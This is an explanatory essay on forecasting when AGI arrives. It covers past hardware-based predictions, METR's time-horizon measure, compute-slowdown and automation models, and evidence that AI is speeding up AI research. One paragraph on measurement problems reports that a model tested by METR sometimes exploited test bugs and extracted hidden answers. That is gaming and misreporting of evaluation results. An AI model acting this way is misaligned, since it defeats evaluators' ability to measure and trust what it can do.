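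People often treat the two kinds of date as one when they retell old forecasts, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, did so in his own. In a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity, he predicted the creation of superhuman intelligence within thirty years, based largely on the steady improvement of hardware. Some accounts therefore say he predicted 2023, but he also said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

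The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave separate dates for the hardware and for human-level AI. In a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he predicted that in about 2023, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he estimated at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. The following year he bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, which left about six years to develop the software.

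Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in 2011 that his forecast for human-level AGI had not changed. It was a skewed distribution that peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028, which is why people quote him for either year.

| Forecast | Hardware | What happened to the hardware | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 10¹² instructions a second for $1 million by about 1986 | A supercomputer first reached 10¹² FLOP/s in 1996, for about $50 million | No separate date |
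| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ a second for $10 million before 2010 | Virginia Tech built one in 2003 for $5.2 million | 2038 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Continued exponential growth | It continued | 2005 to 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ a second in cheap machines in the 2020s | A 2022 graphics card came close | About 2040, in a book the next year |
| Kurzweil, 2001–02 | 2 × 10¹⁶ a second for $1,000 in about 2023 | Short by a factor of several hundred, at standard precision | Turing test by 2029 |
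| Legg, 2011 | No single threshold | | Peak 2025, mean 2028 |

Forecasters' accuracy about hardware has had little to do with their accuracy about intelligence. In 1976 Moravec expected far too much from the falling price of microprocessors, but his later hardware forecasts were much better. He also raised his estimate of what a brain needs tenfold each time, from 10¹² to 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second. Kurzweil's hardware date was badly wrong, but his date for the Turing test is still three years off, and hardly anyone would now call it absurd.

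One reason is that these forecasters considered only the compute needed to run a mind, not the much larger amount needed to train one. A machine that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, enough for a human-level mind by Moravec's estimate, would take about three million years to perform the 10²⁸ FLOP of Cotra's lowest anchor. When Virginia Tech's computer reached Moravec's 1988 threshold, nobody had a program that could have made it intelligent, and the machine was far too slow to produce one by training.

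Good's forecast of 1993, give or take ten years, has failed. Most of the later dates for intelligence either haven't arrived or fall in a period when people disagree about whether AGI is already here. The forecasts by Legg, Vinge and Kurzweil all look more plausible in 2026 than they did in 2015, but they extended much the same trend, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

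## Forecasting from measured abilities and compute growth

Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra based their dates on the brain because no AI system came close enough to doing human work for them to measure the gap. Systems can now complete tasks that take skilled people hours, and most forecasters no longer base their forecasts on the brain. They measure what models can do, relate it to effective compute, and extend both trends until ability reaches some chosen level. They now have to guess which test result would amount to AGI instead of how much compute AGI needs.

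### How METR measures time horizon

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals to do most of its tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

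chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is one half when t = h, so h is the 50 percent time horizon.

For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, h is about 12 hours. Its 80 percent horizon is about 70 minutes, which makes b roughly 0.6. If the curve holds for longer tasks, the model would complete a third of tasks that take a person 40 hours. So a model with a 12-hour horizon will fail some shorter tasks and may complete some longer ones.

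Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a 12-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who lack an experienced employee's background. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals.

### The trend in late 2026

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the 50 percent horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's current fit for the period after 2023 gives a shorter doubling time of 129 days, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158 days. That is about sevenfold growth a year.

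| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours |

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, the result for Opus 4.6 made her forecasts for software engineering look much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

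The intervals are wide because METR is running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of the 228 in its suite take people 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above that length unreliable. Cheating by models also makes their horizons hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test or extracted hidden answers. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these measurements robust.

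METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these abilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

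Results from workplaces are lower too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own employees use AI. At 80 percent success, the METR-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, a forecast from METR's trend would be off by less than two years, given a doubling time of 129 days. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the forecast could be wrong by much more. Epoch AI also tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

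### If compute slows down

Extending a horizon trend to 2030 assumes that whatever drives it will continue, and growth in compute may not. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what a slowdown would do. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

- Y is the 50 percent time horizon.
- C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F turns it into a horizon.
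- E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and λ sets how much more experiments help.
- β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. For that rate to stay steady, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ, which means algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. Algorithmic progress speeds up if E^λ is growing faster than A^β, and slows down if it is growing more slowly, until the two growth rates match. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that at present growth rates this adjustment takes only months.

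Horizons and compute both grew exponentially at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model that is possible only if F is a power law, so that every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If training and experimental compute also grow in step, then

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

where γ is the exponent of the power law. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. Ten times the training compute with the same algorithms then makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Ten times the compute for both training and experiments makes it 7.7 times as long, because the algorithms improve as well.

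If the exponential growth rate of compute halves, say from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, the horizon takes fourteen months to double instead of seven. If this happens at the start of 2028, a milestone that the old trend would reach in 2029 arrives in 2030, and one that it would reach in 2034 arrives in 2040. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown.

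Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. In this forecast, a one-month horizon at 50 percent success arrives in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80 percent success, the delay is seven years. When they assumed that each further increase in compute helps a little less, the delay for a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

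As a test, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. The relationship between compute and horizon was close to a power law over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it levelled off somewhat at the highest compute. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks and don't regard the test as decisive.

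The model's main assumption is that only experimental compute produces better algorithms, so its second equation has no term for researchers. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms make the systems better researchers, and progress accelerates without any more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say the model holds only until such a process begins. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by 45 percent instead of 50. But they assumed the number of researchers grew only 1.6-fold a year, and the research workforce could grow far faster if AI systems count as researchers.

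The recent trend already fits the model poorly. Horizon growth rose from 3.3-fold to about sevenfold a year, so proportionality implies that compute growth should have risen from fivefold to about 14-fold, but it rose nowhere near that much. Developers did change how they used their compute, and Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. A new use for compute can evidently change the ratio between the two growth rates, so it is risky to assume the old ratio will hold until 2033.

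### Coding, AI research and AGI

Forecasters who do include AI researchers often give dates for milestones short of AGI, which are easy to confuse. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Automating AI research also requires choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. AGI has to do essentially all other cognitive work too, such as teaching and running a business. The group's own definition of AGI is stricter, requiring an AI to at least match the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

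An Automated Coder could speed up AI research and so bring AGI closer, but how long that takes depends on the parts of research that aren't coding.

### Kwa's eight parameters

Thomas Kwa's model from February 2026 combines parts that other forecasters had already used. It starts from the formula for research output, L^α × C^ζ, and lets AI take over a growing share of the work:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

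f = σ(v × [ln(C × S) − ln H])

- S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers and C is compute.
- f is the share of research tasks that AI can do.
- α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β again sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.
- H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how readily further effective compute turns into automation.
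- σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1.

In the first equation, software improves faster with more labour and compute, and more slowly as the easy improvements run out. Labour is divided by 1 − f because people work only on what AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and if it does 99 percent, each gets a hundred times as many. In the second equation, AI takes over more tasks as effective compute grows, but never quite all of them.

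In METR's post on the model, Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and that its growth then slows from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. In the model, the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and rises 10 percent a year after that. Kwa also assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and AI could do 25 to 50 percent of research tasks. Raising that share from 50 to 73 percent requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v). Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor is between 4.5 and 67.

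Middling values give a rough date. If AI could do 37.5 percent of tasks in January 2026 and 1/v is 2.85, reaching 99 percent requires about two million times as much effective compute. At the starting growth rate of 13-fold a year (2.6 × 5), that would take 5.7 years, until late 2031. The full model, in which automation speeds the process up while slower compute growth and ideas getting harder to find hold it back, gives a median of 2032.

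Higher values of β and 1/v delay the date most. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the date moves to 2034. Kwa thinks β and 1/v would both have to be high to push it past 2036. The relative importance of labour and compute has little effect, because both are growing quickly.

Kwa left out several things that could speed up progress, such as AI becoming better than people at choosing research directions. But his inputs are guesses, and he doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI did very little of the research before 2025. His starting rate of fivefold a year is higher than most measurements of algorithmic progress. With the 2.7-fold rate that Ho and colleagues found, the rough calculation gives mid-2033.

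### What moved the AI Futures forecast

Kwa's model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. One of them controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last, and Kwa found that changing it could move the forecast date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new models had kept to the faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs, at 80 percent success, from three years to one. Both forecasters also moved their medians for AI that matches top experts about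 a year and a half earlier.

The latest update, from August, brought the dates forward slightly and changed the method. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, so AI Futures now relies most on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that programmers at the leading companies work twice as fast with AI as without it. He assumes that the extra speed (the speedup minus one) doubles every five months until the speedup reaches 20. The extra speed would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives about May 2028.

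The starting value is uncertain. In surveys, Anthropic's employees estimated their speedup at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. An experiment by METR found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought the experiment had missed people who find AI most useful. Starting from 1.04 would put the date in spring 2030.

The group also forecasts from the time horizon and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods give similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this somewhat reassuring, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people guessed the inputs for each method, and they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views. A third member thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

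### AI that speeds up AI research

Three months later METR published evidence that the feedback had begun. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

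Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main public evidence of acceleration. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

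Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Few people had expected such a speedup so soon. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a 20 percent chance, and superforecasters 8 percent, that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. A doubling of that rate in 2026 would be most of the way to a tripling.

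Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, and overall progress is now twice as fast while compute grows at its old pace, algorithms must be improving three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If those matter equally and the compute for experiments hasn't sped up, researchers must be working nine times as fast, since √9 is 3. Cotra's range is four to nine, which she raises to about ten because the easier ideas are already gone. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of 12.

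Kwa's model gives labour less weight, so the same tripling would require researchers to work at least 23 times as fast. Either labour matters more than he guessed, AI also helps people get more out of each experiment, or the doubling is an overestimate. Controlled trials could help decide between these explanations, but they have only begun. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. The trial compared two models on a single task, making a training script run faster.

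This feedback undermines forecasts based on hardware alone. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the pace of progress can't double unless compute growth doubles, but the pace at Anthropic apparently has doubled. At 15-fold growth a year, a gap of seven orders of magnitude takes six years to close. If the pace doubles, growth becomes 225-fold a year (15 × 15), and the gap closes in three years with the same chips. A forecast based only on chip sales would miss this change.

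### What could still hold it back

Compute may still limit this feedback. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so if they produce ideas faster, they may have to wait for chips. In Kwa's model with α at 0.25, AI that does 99 percent of research tasks multiplies labour by a hundred but research output by only about three, unless compute grows too. AI workers also use chips that could otherwise train models or run experiments, and in Kwa's fastest scenarios the compute available to each human or AI coder falls. Developers must also train new models to benefit fully from better algorithms. When AI Futures added this step to its model in August, very rapid progress after the Automated Coder became less likely in the model.

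Progress also slows as new ideas get harder to find. Cotra points out that AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace, because the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but most AGI forecasts cover a much longer period.

The effects of AI could also lag well behind its abilities. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the pace of those effects will depend more on organizations than on capability. Their view is compatible with an early date for AGI, since a hospital could take ten years to reorganize around a system that could do the work on the day it arrived.
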